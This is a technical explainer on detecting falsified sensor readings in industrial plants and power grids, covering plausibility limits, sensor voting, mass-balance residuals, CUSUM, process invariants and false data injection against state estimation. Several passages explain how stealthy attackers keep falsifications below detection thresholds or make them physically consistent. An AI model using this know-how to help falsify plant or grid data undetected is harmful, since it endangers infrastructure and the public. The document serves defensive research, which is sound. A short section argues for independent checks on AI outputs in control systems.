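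The frozen-value rule misses a false value that varies slightly. It also misses a tide gauge whose intake is wrapped in debris, because the gauge's readings are almost flat but still change a little. The noise rules can catch both if they run on the original readings, before a data historian removes the small changes.

The timestamp rule runs only when a message arrives, so it cannot detect that messages have stopped. The missing-update rule therefore needs its own timer. The timestamp should come from the device that took the reading. If a gateway keeps resending the last value and stamps each copy with the current time, an hour-old reading will look fresh.

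All of these rules can miss a false reading that changes slowly. Suppose the water rises from 150 centimetres by 2 centimetres a minute, but someone alters the reading so that it rises by only 1 centimetre a minute. After two hours the gauge shows 270 centimetres and the water stands at 390. The reading has stayed in the normal band, moved at a plausible rate and arrived on time. U.S. IOOS writes that real-time checks cannot detect gradual drift. To detect such a change, the PLC must compare the gauge with another measurement, such as a second gauge or the volume of water that has passed through the flow meters.

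### The PLC coding practices

*Secure PLC Coding Practices* (Brodsky, Fluchs, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) lists 20 practices that engineers can mostly carry out with functions their PLCs already have. Two of the practices concern physical plausibility.

Practice 11 is to install instruments that the PLC can check against each other, such as by comparing a burner's heat with the rise in a boiler's temperature. A plant can also measure the same quantity in two ways, or send one measurement along two routes. For example, a separate logger might tap a level gauge's 4 to 20 milliamp loop and send its values over its own connection. If the logger records 390 centimetres while the operators' screen shows 270, something has probably changed the value between the loop and the screen. If the gauge itself is wrong, the logger and the screen will show the same wrong value.

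Practice 12 is to check how long things take. Filling the tank from 100 to 300 centimetres takes 100 minutes at the usual rate and at least 20 at the fastest. If the gauge shows the job finished after 10 minutes, or still unfinished after four hours, the PLC raises an alarm. A timer can also catch a value that stays constant when it should follow a cycle, such as the daily rise and fall of flow into a sewage works. Brodsky and colleagues note that odd timing can reveal a replay, although a recording of a complete normal cycle would have the right duration.

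They also recommend setting alarm limits in the PLC rather than in the software behind the operators' screens. That software receives fewer data updates than the PLC, and plants generally control changes to it less strictly. Someone can still tamper with the limits, for example by changing an alarm delay from 1.3 seconds to five minutes, so the PLC should reject settings outside a sensible range.

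For critical alarms, the list includes a trap, which is a second piece of logic that checks whether the alarm is on when it should be. A reading of 410 centimetres with no alarm would mean something had suppressed the alarm, as rogue code did in the Triton attack on industrial safety controllers. An intruder who can rewrite the whole PLC program can also remove the trap.

### Duplicate sensors and voting

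A second gauge can show that something is wrong, but not which gauge is wrong. With three gauges, the PLC can use the middle reading, or median. If they read 2.10, 2.12 and 3.40 metres, the median is 2.12, while the average is 2.54, more than 40 centimetres too high. If only one gauge is false, the median always stays within the range of the two true readings, no matter how large the error is.

A median vote among three gauges fails when two give similar false readings. If the gauges read 2.10, 3.38 and 3.40 metres and the true level is 2.10, the median is 3.38. A median needs at least 2*f* + 1 sensors to withstand *f* false ones, so five gauges are needed to withstand two false ones.

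Voting can also hide a fault. A median of 2.12 metres looks normal, and if nobody repairs the third gauge, a second failure could leave two bad gauges and only one good one. The PLC should therefore report any gauge whose reading strays from the median. For differences between neighbouring tide gauges, U.S. IOOS gives example limits of 3 centimetres for a suspect reading and 5 centimetres for a failed one.

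A system with duplicate on/off switches decides whether to act by counting how many have tripped. If either of two high-level switches can stop the inflow, the protection still works when one switch is dead, but a single false signal stops the plant. Requiring both switches to agree prevents that false stop, but then one dead switch disables the protection. A two-out-of-three vote can tolerate one switch with either fault.

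### Common-cause failure

Voting depends on sensors failing independently. Suppose each of three high-level switches has a 1 percent chance of failing when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about 0.03 percent. If a tenth of each switch's failures affect all three at once, the chance rises to about 0.12 percent. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and here they account for most of the risk. The calculation covers only random failures and excludes attacks.

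Duplicate sensors can share equipment, software and maintenance as well as a location, so one problem can affect them all. Water in a common cable can disturb three gauges at once, and a failing power supply can lower all three currents. Gauges from one maker may have the same software flaw or factory password. An intruder on a shared network may be able to alter all their values. A technician who calibrates them with the same faulty reference will give them all the same error. Comparing the level sensors at Taum Sauk with each other would probably not have revealed the problem, because they shared the conduit that came loose.

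Gauges that use different measuring principles share fewer weaknesses. A radar gauge on the roof times an echo from the water surface, while a pressure gauge near the floor responds to the weight of the water above it. U.S. IOOS lists ice and a bees' nest in the sensor's horn among the causes of radar trouble, and neither need affect a pressure gauge. Moisture in its air tube or changes in water density can make a pressure gauge misread, but they don't affect radar. A false radio signal aimed at the radar would leave the pressure reading unchanged.

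U.S. IOOS considers neighbouring gauges with different technologies and separate service dates the ideal check, but says that cost may rule them out in most cases. Gauges with different technologies also tend to disagree more in normal operation than gauges of the same type. If foam often raises a radar gauge's reading by 4 centimetres, for example, a 3-centimetre limit on the difference between the gauges is too tight.

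A backup that rarely operates can be inoperable without anyone noticing, as the high-level switch at Buncefield was. The PLC can compare two gauges every minute, but a high-level switch normally stays in one position until the tank is almost full, so only a test shows whether it works.

### Why the checks belong outside the AI model

A fixed rule for rejecting implausible readings is easier to trust than an AI model that learns from the raw readings which ones are plausible. An engineer can test the rule at 9, 10 and 11 centimetres a minute and know what it will do at every other rate. The model's response to a jump of 30 centimetres depends on its training records and could change each time someone retrains it. A false reading could also distort both the model's recommendation and its judgement of that reading. Separate checks avoid this problem, and they keep running if the model crashes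 or the operators switch it off.

CISA and its partners recommend safe operating bounds for OT devices, partly to detect AI drift. Where AI changes control logic directly, they advise adding safety thresholds, alternative sensors or other points where a person can intervene, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also expect that more experienced operators can move from fixed limits towards anomaly detection for subtler faults. A plant still has good reason to keep fixed limits alongside a learned detector because they need few resources, although they miss disturbances inside the normal range.

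The PLC can also check the model's output. In one example from Brodsky and colleagues, an operator enters a valve setting that must lie between 0 and 100, and the PLC replaces any value outside that range with zero, which is presumably safe. The same line of code works when the setting comes from an AI system.

### Tight limits during start-up and maintenance

Tight limits cause the most trouble when the plant is not running normally. Since the tank usually gains 2 centimetres a minute, an engineer might set the rate limit at 3. The first time the outlet pump stopped, the level would rise by up to 10 centimetres a minute and the PLC would reject correct readings from a working gauge.

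Start-up and maintenance can produce readings that violate even the wider limits. A tank emptied for cleaning stays below the 100-centimetre warning limit for the first part of its refill. During calibration, a technician may step the gauge's output from the bottom of its range to the top. After a PLC restart, the program may have no earlier reading to compare with, and if its memory starts at zero, a true level of 150 centimetres looks like a jump of 150 centimetres.

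An emergency can also push a true reading past a limit. If a pipe bursts, the water level might fall by 30 centimetres a minute, and a PLC that silently discarded the readings would hide the leak. Every rejected reading should therefore raise an alarm, even if the automatic controls stop using it.

Plants can reduce false alarms by using different limits for start-up, normal running and maintenance. But anyone who can switch equipment to maintenance mode can relax its checks. Brodsky and colleagues recommend an alarm whenever a PLC leaves its normal run mode. Operators who know about the work can acknowledge the alarm, and a reminder appears on their screen near the end of the shift. The same alarm and reminder would suit a sensor check that someone has switched off for maintenance.

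U.S. IOOS warns that choosing limits may take several rounds of trial and error. A plant can test new limits without letting them affect control, over a few weeks that include at least one start-up and one calibration, and then count the true readings they would have rejected.

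## Comparing readings with the physics of the process

An attacker who slowly falsifies a water tank's level reading can keep it within every limit for that gauge, but the reading will disagree with the flow meters. The difference between inflow and outflow determines how fast the level should change. A physics-based check uses a relation like this to predict the next reading, then tests the residual, which is the difference between the predicted and reported values.

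### The mass balance of a tank

For a tank with straight walls, the model is a mass balance:

area × dh/dt = inflow − outflow

Here h is the water level, dh/dt is its rate of change, and the area is that of the tank's floor. Readings arrive one at a time, so software uses a version that moves in steps:

ĥₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (inflowₖ − outflowₖ) × Δt ÷ area

Here k is the index of the reading, Δt is the time between consecutive readings, and the hat on ĥ marks a prediction. In the example tank, the level rises by 2 centimetres a minute when the inflow is 60 cubic metres an hour and the outflow is 48. If the gauge reads 150 centimetres now, the model predicts 152 a minute later. A reading of 152.1 would give a residual of 0.1 centimetres, while a gauge stuck at 150 would give a residual of 2.

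Each prediction starts from the latest reported level. A stuck gauge therefore produces the same 2-centimetre residual every minute, even though the gap between the reported and actual water levels keeps growing.

The model also has errors. If the inlet meter reads 2 percent too high, the prediction will be 0.2 centimetres too high every minute. A leak or an unmetered hose has a similar effect. The test in the second step has to tolerate such errors without missing real tampering.

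### The linear state-space model

Most processes involve several quantities that affect one another. Engineers often describe them with a linear state-space model, which has two equations:

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + εₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + D uₖ + eₖ

- x is the state, a list of the quantities that describe the process, including any that have no sensor.
- u is the list of inputs, such as commands to pumps and valves.
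- y is the list of sensor readings.
- A describes how the state develops if nobody intervenes, and B describes the effect of the inputs.
- C converts the state into readings. D covers inputs that affect a reading immediately, and is usually zero because equipment takes time to respond.
- ε is random disturbance in the process and e is sensor noise. Both average zero.

For the example tank, x is the level and u contains the two flows. A is 1 because the level stays the same when no water flows. B contains Δt ÷ area for the inflow and −Δt ÷ area for the outflow. C is 1 and D is 0. With these values, the first equation becomes the mass balance again.

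The software predicts the next readings by estimating the current state from the latest readings and inputs, moving that estimate forward one step with the first equation, and multiplying the result by C. Grid operators often use only the second equation to compare readings from many meters at one moment, a method called state estimation.

The numbers in A, B and C can come from physical laws or from fitting the model to recorded data, which engineers call system identification. If the recording contains no commands or flows, they can still fit an autoregressive model, which predicts a sensor's next reading from a weighted sum of its own recent readings:

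ŷₖ₊₁ = α₀ + α₁yₖ + α₂yₖ₋₁ + …

The weights α come from the fit. If the tank's level has been rising by 2 centimetres a minute, this model will predict a rise of another 2 centimetres in the next minute. But if the gauge sticks, the model may predict a constant level after a few minutes, because it has no information about the water still flowing in.

### Adding up small residuals

The simplest test compares each residual separately with a threshold. With a threshold of 3 centimetres and a prediction every minute, this test would never detect the stuck gauge, because the residual stays at 2 centimetres.

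A cumulative sum test (CUSUM) keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. After each reading, the software updates it:

S = max(0, S + |r| − d)

Here |r| is the size of the residual, and d is an allowance for normal error. The software raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, then resets S to zero. In normal operation |r| should be smaller than d on average, so S keeps falling back towards zero. Without the maximum with zero, S could become very negative during a quiet night, and an attack the next morning would have to offset that before it caused an alarm.

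The table shows the result for the example tank with d = 0.6 centimetres and a threshold of 5, ignoring noise.

| False reading | Residual each minute | Added to S each minute | Alarm | Gap between gauge and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2.0 cm | 1.4 cm | Minute 4 | 8 cm |
| Rises at half the true rate | 1.0 cm | 0.4 cm | Minute 13 | 13 cm |
| Drifts by 0.8 cm a minute | 0.8 cm | 0.2 cm | Minute 26 | 21 cm |
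| Drifts by 0.5 cm a minute | 0.5 cm | Nothing | Never | 30 cm after an hour |

The second row shows the slowly falsified level that passed every rule for a single sensor. CUSUM detects it after 13 minutes. The drift in the last row is always smaller than the allowance, so S stays at zero however long the drift continues.

Reducing d to 0.4 would catch the last drift in minute 51. However, the inlet meter's 2 percent error already accounts for half of that allowance, and ordinary noise could account for the rest and cause false alarms. Adding a second balance over an hour works better here, because the false drift adds 30 centimetres in that time and the meter error only 12. A threshold of 20 centimetres would distinguish the two. A drift of 0.3 centimetres a minute could still pass both tests.

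### Measuring the harm below the threshold

An attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold can keep the falsification just small enough to avoid an alarm. By definition, no detector catches such an attack, so detection rates cannot be used to compare detectors against it. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed two other measures. The first is how far an undetected attack can push a quantity, such as a water level, per unit of time. The second is the average time between false alarms, calculated by dividing the length of a normal run by the number of alarms in it. They preferred this to a false-alarm rate because operators can immediately understand how an hourly alarm would affect their work.

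A higher threshold lengthens the time between false alarms but allows more harm. One detector is better than another if it allows less harm for the same time between false alarms.

In the example tank, a threshold of 3 centimetres on each residual would let an attacker shift the reading by almost 3 centimetres a minute, or about 180 centimetres an hour. With CUSUM, the attacker could shift it once by the 5-centimetre threshold and after that by only the allowance of 0.6 centimetres a minute, for a total of about 41 centimetres in the first hour. Most of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues reviewed had used the weaker test, which checks each residual separately.

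#### The pH experiment

They first tried their measures on SWaT, where one of the six stages controls acidity. That stage's PLC starts a pump that adds hydrochloric acid when the pH rises above 7.05, and stops the pump when the pH falls below 6.95. If the pH drops below 5, the acid can damage filter membranes, pipes and sensor probes.

In one trial, false readings made the pH look high, so the pump kept adding acid. Both tests raised an alarm. In another, the pump kept running while its reported status was off, and only CUSUM detected the attack. Urbina and colleagues warn that such results can be misleading, since it is easy to create attacks that a detector will catch.

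They then let the attacker adapt to the detector. The choice of model mattered a lot because the water responds to acid with a delay and in a strongly nonlinear way. An undetected attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model, but needed more than five minutes against the most detailed nonlinear model. No model could prevent this indefinitely, and the comparison covered only settings with about two minutes or less between false alarms. No operator would accept so many alarms, and raising the threshold to reduce them would let larger manipulations go undetected.

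#### The water level

The results were better for a tank, where the mass balance gives an accurate model. The PLC closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attacker has to hide 0.3 metres of water to cause an overflow. Urbina and colleagues calculated the effect of 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. When they tested each residual alone, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and those caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented an overflow at a setting with 170 minutes between false alarms.

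They considered this tolerable, but it amounts to more than eight false alarms a day from one tank. A waterworks with 50 such tanks would have over 400 a day. The estimate is rough because the normal run lasted eight hours, long enough for only about three alarms at this setting.

#### Data from a large water system

Urbina and colleagues also recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large water facility in the United States, where one central computer communicated with 106 PLCs. Most of the signals (91.5 percent) never changed, and only 3.2 percent varied continuously.

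The researchers had no equations for this plant, so they fitted autoregressive models. They also could not attack a working waterworks, so they calculated how far false readings could deviate in ten minutes without triggering an alarm. CUSUM again limited the attacker to smaller deviations than testing each residual on its own.

They then searched the recording for signals that rose and fell together, and found 4,310 significantly correlated pairs. A model of two closely related signals limited the harm an attacker could do more than a model of one signal, provided that the attacker controlled only one of the two. Searching for correlations is useful in an older plant with poor documentation, because the operator can find related sensors without knowing how the pipes connect. But two signals may also move together by coincidence or because both follow daily demand, and such a pair might stop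 moving together on a holiday even when the plant is working normally.

#### Simulated attacks on grid frequency

Some attacks would have damaged real equipment. For example, an attacker would have had to switch SWaT's pumps on and off rapidly to falsify pump commands without being detected. Urbina and colleagues therefore simulated attacks on the equipment that keeps a power grid's frequency near 60 hertz. The detector received the correct commands and true sensor readings, but the equipment carried out different commands.

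The state-space model limited the harm about ten times better than the autoregressive model, because it included the commands and could predict their effect. The harm also depended on the type of controller. With a proportional controller, which responds only to the current error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz. A proportional-integral controller, which also responds to the sum of past errors, steadily corrected the frequency until the attacker had to stop interfering to avoid an alarm. The frequency could still deviate considerably in the meantime.

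This correction did nothing against false sensor readings, which had the same long-term effect with both controllers. Sensor attacks are also easier to hide because the attacker can choose exactly what the detector receives. An attacker who controls a pump or generator cannot fully predict the resulting readings.

#### When the residual stays at zero

An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report whatever the model predicts while the process does something else. In the example tank, the attacker would need to falsify only the level and one flow meter, as long as the false readings were consistent. If the gauge reports a constant level and the outlet meter reports 60 cubic metres an hour, the readings satisfy the mass balance while the tank fills.

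In their survey of physics-based detection, Urbina and colleagues advise stating which devices a check has to trust. A monitor that receives the readings from the level gauge and both flow meters through one PLC has to trust that PLC. Wiring one flow meter separately to the monitor would remove part of this dependence.

### Fitting the equations automatically

Few plants have a complete set of equations. According to Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, a group from Singapore's public utility board worked for months on a model of SWaT without succeeding. Their own program, GeCo, fits an equation for every sensor and actuator to recordings of normal operation. For each signal it tries sums and products of up to three other signals and keeps the combination with the smallest squared error. For SWaT's first tank it found:

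levelₖ₊₁ = 1.0 × levelₖ + 0.192 × inflowₖ − 0.197 × outflowₖ + 0.009

This equation is nearly the tank's mass balance, which nobody had supplied. The coefficients for inflow and outflow are almost equal, as they should be, because a litre leaving the tank changes the level as much as a litre arriving. An engineer can check the equation for coefficients that make no physical sense.

GeCo runs a separate CUSUM for each equation. It sets the allowance d to the average residual in the training data plus one standard deviation. The alarm threshold is the highest total reached in normal operation, multiplied by a safety margin. GeCo also limits how far the total can rise, so that an alarm ends soon after the readings return to normal.

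Having an equation for each signal helps operators find the cause of an alarm. In one SWaT attack, the attacker set a pressure reading too high, and GeCo raised alarms for that reading and for the level of a tank further along the process. Wolsing and colleagues showed GeCo's alarms for three attacks to six people with industrial experience, who misinterpreted only one of the 18 cases. They had more trouble with a false alarm, which three of them recognised, while two others said they could not find an attack.

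Training can be slow because the program tries so many combinations. It took 15 hours for SWaT on a computer with 128 processor threads, and almost 47 days for a water distribution testbed with more than twice as many signals. Telling the program which equipment is connected would shorten the search, but it might then miss useful relations that nobody had thought of.

GeCo also worked without changes on a benchmark from the chemical industry, where it caught all five attacks in 6.7 hours of data and raised no false alarms. GeCo caught many attacks, but none of these attackers had adapted to its thresholds, so the results do not measure how much harm an attacker could do while staying below them.

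### Process invariants

A process invariant is a relation between readings that holds whenever the plant works normally. The tank's mass balance is one, but many are simpler, such as "if the inlet valve is open, the inlet flow is above 50 cubic metres an hour". The software checks each invariant continuously and raises an alarm when one fails. Operators can then start their investigation from the rule that failed.

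Engineers can write invariants from a plant's drawings and control logic, but even experts get some wrong. A rule about an inlet valve, for example, might fail during the few seconds that the water takes to start moving. Wolsing and colleagues collected 63 published rules for SWaT, then discarded 16 that caused too many false alarms and 14 that were duplicates, which left 33.

Software can also find invariants in recorded data. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants* (Feng et al., 2019) describes a two-step method. The software first converts each moment of the recording into a list of simple statements, such as "pump on" or "level rising at the filling rate". It then searches for statements that always occur together. For the example tank, it might find that the level rises quickly whenever the inlet pump is on and the outlet pump is off.

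Data mining can find relations that engineers overlooked, but it can also find coincidences. If an operator always tested a pump on Monday mornings, when demand was high, the software might learn that the pump runs only at high demand. The first test on a Sunday, when demand was low, would then raise a false alarm.

The Singapore University of Technology and Design, which runs SWaT, lists invariants derived from design and data in its *Summary of available datasets*. *Anomaly detection using invariant rules in Industrial Control Systems* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended mining to rules about how readings change over time. *InvarLLM* (2024) describes using a language model to extract the rules.

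Wolsing and colleagues compared written rules, mined rules and GeCo on SWaT's recording of 36 attacks.

| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 33 rules written by experts | 52.8% | 3 |
| Rules mined with Feng and colleagues' method | 86.1% | 182 |
| GeCo's fitted equations with CUSUM | 86.1% | 4 |

The mined rules caught as many attacks as GeCo but raised about 40 false alarms a day. Part of GeCo's advantage probably comes from CUSUM, since a brief disturbance that breaks a fixed rule may add too little to the running total to cause an alarm. Wolsing and colleagues also chose two of GeCo's parameters separately for each dataset, which may have helped.

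### Why invariants miss attacks on SWaT

Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) report much lower detection counts for mined invariants in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*. They developed the rules to filter training data, but also checked them against SWaT's attacks, which they grouped into 35 continuous periods. Five invariants caught 12 of the 35, and nine caught 20.

The software extracts two kinds of invariant, or rule, from data. One links a pump or valve to the flow it should produce, and the other is a tank's mass balance. The software sets each rule's tolerance at 1.5 times the residual that 99.9 percent of normal readings stay below. An attack counts as caught if more than 1 percent of the readings taken during it break a rule.

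The nine-rule result is probably optimistic because Nijsse and colleagues chose the settings that produced it after seeing an attack in the test data. The five rules had missed a ten-hour attack that drained water through the filter-cleaning system. The researchers then relaxed the software's requirements for accepting a rule, which added a balance for another tank and exposed the attack.

More rules also meant more false signals. The share of normal readings that broke at least one rule rose from 0.21 to 0.36 percent, though the filter allows up to 1 percent. With a reading every five seconds, a plant that raised an alarm for each such reading would get about 62 false alarms a day instead of 36. Many might come from the same disturbance, but an operator would need some way of combining them.

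Nijsse and colleagues also cite a similar result from an earlier audit, Geumhwan Cho's *Attack-level failure analysis of invariant-rule-based anomaly detection in industrial control systems* (2026). Mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of SWaT's 36 attacks. Nijsse and colleagues say the others were missed because they targeted stages without meters or caused changes that stayed within normal noise.

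#### Missing meters

Without a meter on the outlet, the example tank has no usable mass balance. If the gauge freezes, its constant reading could also mean that the outflow has risen to match the inflow, and no other reading can rule this out. The same problem limited Nijsse and colleagues' rules on the water distribution testbed. Consumers there drew water through unmetered connections, so the software found no reliable tank balance, and its seven rules for pumps and valves caught only 3 of 14 attacks. On a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, the software found three weak balances and no pump or valve rules.

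A meter may also be too unreliable to use. Nijsse and colleagues left out SWaT's chemical analysers, which drifted too far between the normal recording and the attacks as reagents ran out and probes became dirty. As a result, their rules cannot check the chemical readings.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports a similar gap in a live test, where teams attacked a water treatment testbed protected by invariants. The invariants caught 10 of 18 attacks immediately. One of the missed attacks involved the filter-cleaning stage, for which the detector had no rules. Six others, including one that disrupted an operator screen, did not disturb the process while the observers were watching. Physics-based checks cannot detect such attacks until they affect the process, so a plant also needs to monitor its computers and network.

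#### Changes within normal noise

Suppose 99.9 percent of the example tank's normal residuals are below 0.8 centimetres. Nijsse and colleagues' method would set the tolerance at 1.2 centimetres, so a false drift of 1 centimetre a minute would never break the rule. CUSUM could catch that drift in minute 13 because it adds up the residuals, while the rule tests each one separately.

Limits can also be too loose because they combine different operating conditions. Depending on which pumps are running, the tank's level may normally fall by up to 8 centimetres a minute or rise by up to 10. A single limit for all conditions would have to allow this whole range, so a frozen gauge, which shows no change, would pass. When both pumps are running, the level should rise by about 2 centimetres a minute, and a limit of 1 to 3 for that condition would expose the frozen gauge.

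*SAIN* describes software that sets such limits automatically. It analyses the PLC's program to identify operating states, divides the recorded data by state, and calculates separate limits for each. This requires access to the program and enough normal data from every state. A state that occurs only during an annual shutdown may appear once in the recording or not at all, and the engineer then has to choose between a loose limit and frequent false alarms.

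## Cross-checking meters across a power grid

A power grid allows many more cross-checks than a tank, where the mass balance compares one level gauge with two flow meters. The laws of electricity link each meter's reading to those of its neighbours, and operators install more meters than they strictly need. Control centres combine the readings in a calculation called state estimation, which also helps them find bad meters.

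### State estimation

A grid's state is the set of voltages at its buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Each voltage has a magnitude and a phase angle. In an alternating-current (AC) grid the voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the phase angle measures how far the wave at one bus is ahead of the wave at a reference bus. Engineers who know the state, the wiring and the properties of the lines can calculate the power flow on every line. State estimation works backwards from the measured flows and voltages to the state:

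z = h(x) + e

- z is the list of m meter readings.
- x is the list of n unknown magnitudes and angles, where n is smaller than m.
- h stands for the grid equations, which convert a state into the readings it should produce.
- e is the list of measurement errors. The error of meter i averages zero and has a standard deviation of σᵢ.

Because the meters have errors, usually no state fits all the readings exactly. The software therefore chooses the estimate x̂ that makes this sum as small as possible:

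J = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂))² ÷ σᵢ²

Here Σ adds up the terms for all m meters, and zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂) is the residual of meter i. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight, so engineers call this a weighted least-squares fit.

The operator can also use the sum J to test the readings. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, and its average is m − n. The operator chooses a false-alarm rate α and looks up the limit τ that J exceeds with probability α in normal operation. The software raises an alarm when J is above τ.

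In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) applied this test to the IEEE 14-bus grid, a model grid that researchers share. They used 68 readings to estimate 27 unknowns, which leaves 41 degrees of freedom. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the limit for J is 56.9.

### A feeder with two branches

Suppose a feeder, a line that supplies a district, splits into two branches. The feeder's meter reads 100 megawatts, and the branch meters read 60 and 40. Each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, and the lines lose no power. The two branch flows are the only unknowns, because the feeder must carry their sum. Three readings and two unknowns leave one degree of freedom, so the chi-square limit for a 1 percent false-alarm rate is 6.63.

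If someone falsifies the first branch's reading to 66 megawatts, the branches add up to 106 while the feeder still reads 100. The best fit spreads the 6-megawatt gap evenly over the three meters.

| Meter | True flow | Reading | Fitted value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder | 100 | 100 | 102 | −2 |
| First branch | 60 | 66 | 64 | 2 |
| Second branch | 40 | 40 | 38 | 2 |

J is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so an alarm sounds. But all three residuals are the same size, so the test cannot identify the false meter. The readings would be the same if the feeder carried 106 megawatts and its meter read 6 megawatts too low.

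A second meter on the first branch would show which reading is false. If it reads 60, the operator can use the largest-normalised-residual test, which divides each residual by its standard deviation in normal operation. The usual threshold is 3, according to *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026). The false meter scores 4.6, the accurate meter on the same branch 3.1, and the other two 1.9 each. The software discards the highest-scoring reading and repeats the fit, and the remaining three readings agree perfectly.

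The test can still miss small errors. With the original three meters, J equals the square of the gap divided by three, so a false shift of up to 4.4 megawatts in one reading would not cause an alarm. Adding up residuals over time, as CUSUM does for a tank, could expose a small shift that persists.

### False readings that agree with each other

If the first branch reads 66 megawatts and the feeder reads 106, the readings add up and J is zero, so the test misses the 6-megawatt error in the estimate. It would also miss the error if both readings were 50 megawatts too high.

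Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that false readings can shift a grid's estimated state by any amount without changing the residuals, provided that the changes are consistent with the grid model. The paper expands a 2009 conference paper that showed this for whole grids. The proof covers the DC model, a linear approximation of the grid equations, and they confirmed it in simulations of the IEEE 9-, 14-, 30-, 118- and 300-bus grids. In the largest grid, an attacker who wanted to set one chosen unknown to a false value usually needed to control only 10 of the 1,122 meters.

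Liu, Ning and Reiter also explained why such an attack is difficult. The attacker has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and has to alter readings from meters that are often in guarded substations. Experienced operators might notice something wrong, and the DC model becomes less accurate in large grids. However, such attacks can still work against control-room software. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites an experiment in which false data biased a state-of-the-art estimator by more than 50 percent without triggering an alarm.

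*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, February 2026) extends the argument to AC grids and to other tests. J measures how far the actual readings are from the set of all readings that the AC equations allow, after scaling for each meter's accuracy. False readings that stay close to this set therefore pass any test that relies on this distance. The limit also applies to detectors that learn from past data which readings belong together, if they score new readings only by how well they fit the learned pattern.

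Xiao and Weng also proved that someone can produce such readings without knowing the grid's line parameters, by learning from past measurements. Operators therefore have a reason to protect the historian and any copies of its data that outside companies hold. The proof assumes that the learned model reproduces past readings exactly, which is impossible when the readings contain random noise. The simulations are more realistic evidence because they included 2 percent noise. They covered IEEE grids with 14, 30, 39, 57, 118 and 200 buses.

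In one series of trials, the chi-squared test caught 3.0 to 7.6 percent of the false data, depending on the size of the shift. Since the test had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent, this was little better than chance. A learned detector did slightly worse. Detection improved when the attacker had less past data or could alter fewer meters, and it rose sharply once the number of altered meters fell below a certain minimum.

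### Readings with too little noise

Some false readings fit the grid equations too well. A neural network that generates a complete set of readings may reproduce the predictable part of the data but leave out much of the random noise. J is then unusually small, and the standard test flags only large values.

Liu, Wu and Liu therefore added a lower limit. On the 14-bus grid, their test raises an alarm if J is below 25.0 or above 59.7. The median J was 40.2 for normal readings and between 1.9 and 10.0 for three kinds of machine-generated readings. Across the 14-bus and 118-bus grids, the two-sided test caught 89 to 99 percent of these attacks, while the standard test caught at most 5 percent. The two-sided test had a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent.

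The lower limit on J is useful only when there are many spare meters. The feeder example has only one, and J falls below 0.1 about a quarter of the time in normal operation, so a value that low is weak evidence of a problem. The method also depends on the kind of noise, and detection fell to between 70 and 88 percent when the noise was not normally distributed or when errors at different meters were correlated.

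The test can still work after the network changes, as long as the software updates its grid model. In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) set the limits for one layout of the 14-bus grid and then added or removed lines. The two-sided test worked equally well on the new layouts, while a detector trained on raw readings stopped catching attacks.

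The limitation that Xiao and Weng described still applies to the two-sided test. If an attacker adds a consistent shift to genuine readings, the readings keep their noise and J stays in its normal range. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who know about the lower limit and adapt to it.

### Protecting meters

An operator can prevent fully consistent false data by making some meters hard to falsify, for example with guards, video surveillance and tamper-proof communication. In the feeder example, protecting the two branch meters is enough, because a false feeder reading would then disagree with their sum. If only the feeder's meter were protected, an attacker could still falsely report 66 and 34 for the branches, which add up to the correct total of 100.

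*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* gives the general rule that protecting a basic set of meters, meaning one that is enough to calculate every unknown, is necessary and sufficient to detect the attacks that Liu, Ning and Reiter described. Bi and Zhang point out that a basic set has as many meters as there are unknowns, which can mean several hundred in a large grid.

Bi and Zhang therefore looked for the smallest set of meters that protects a chosen part of the state, such as the buses that supply a critical area. The operator can extend the protection later. A poorly chosen set can leave many unknowns exposed even if it contains many meters. Finding the best set is computationally hard, and Bi and Zhang's exact method might take days for a 300-bus grid. Their approximate method took seconds and gave nearly the same result.

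Even when some meters are protected, the others can still be wrong. In the feeder example with protected branch meters, someone could shift the feeder's reading by 4.4 megawatts without causing an alarm. The estimate would be wrong by less than that, because the fit also uses the branch readings.

### Phasor measurements and load forecasts

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) directly measures the voltage magnitude and phase angle at a bus, so the operator can compare its reading with the estimate from the other meters. As with duplicate sensors, this helps only if the PMU's data takes a separate route from the other meters' data. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) notes that protected meters and PMUs both require expensive upgrades.

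A load forecast is cheaper because grid operators already predict demand from the weather, the time of day and past consumption. Suppose the forecast for the first branch is 60 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 5. The software can add it to the fit as a fourth, less accurate reading. The consistent false readings of 106, 66 and 40 then give a J of 1.4 instead of zero. This is still far below the limit, which is now 9.21 because there are two degrees of freedom. A consistent shift would have to exceed about 15 megawatts to cause an alarm.

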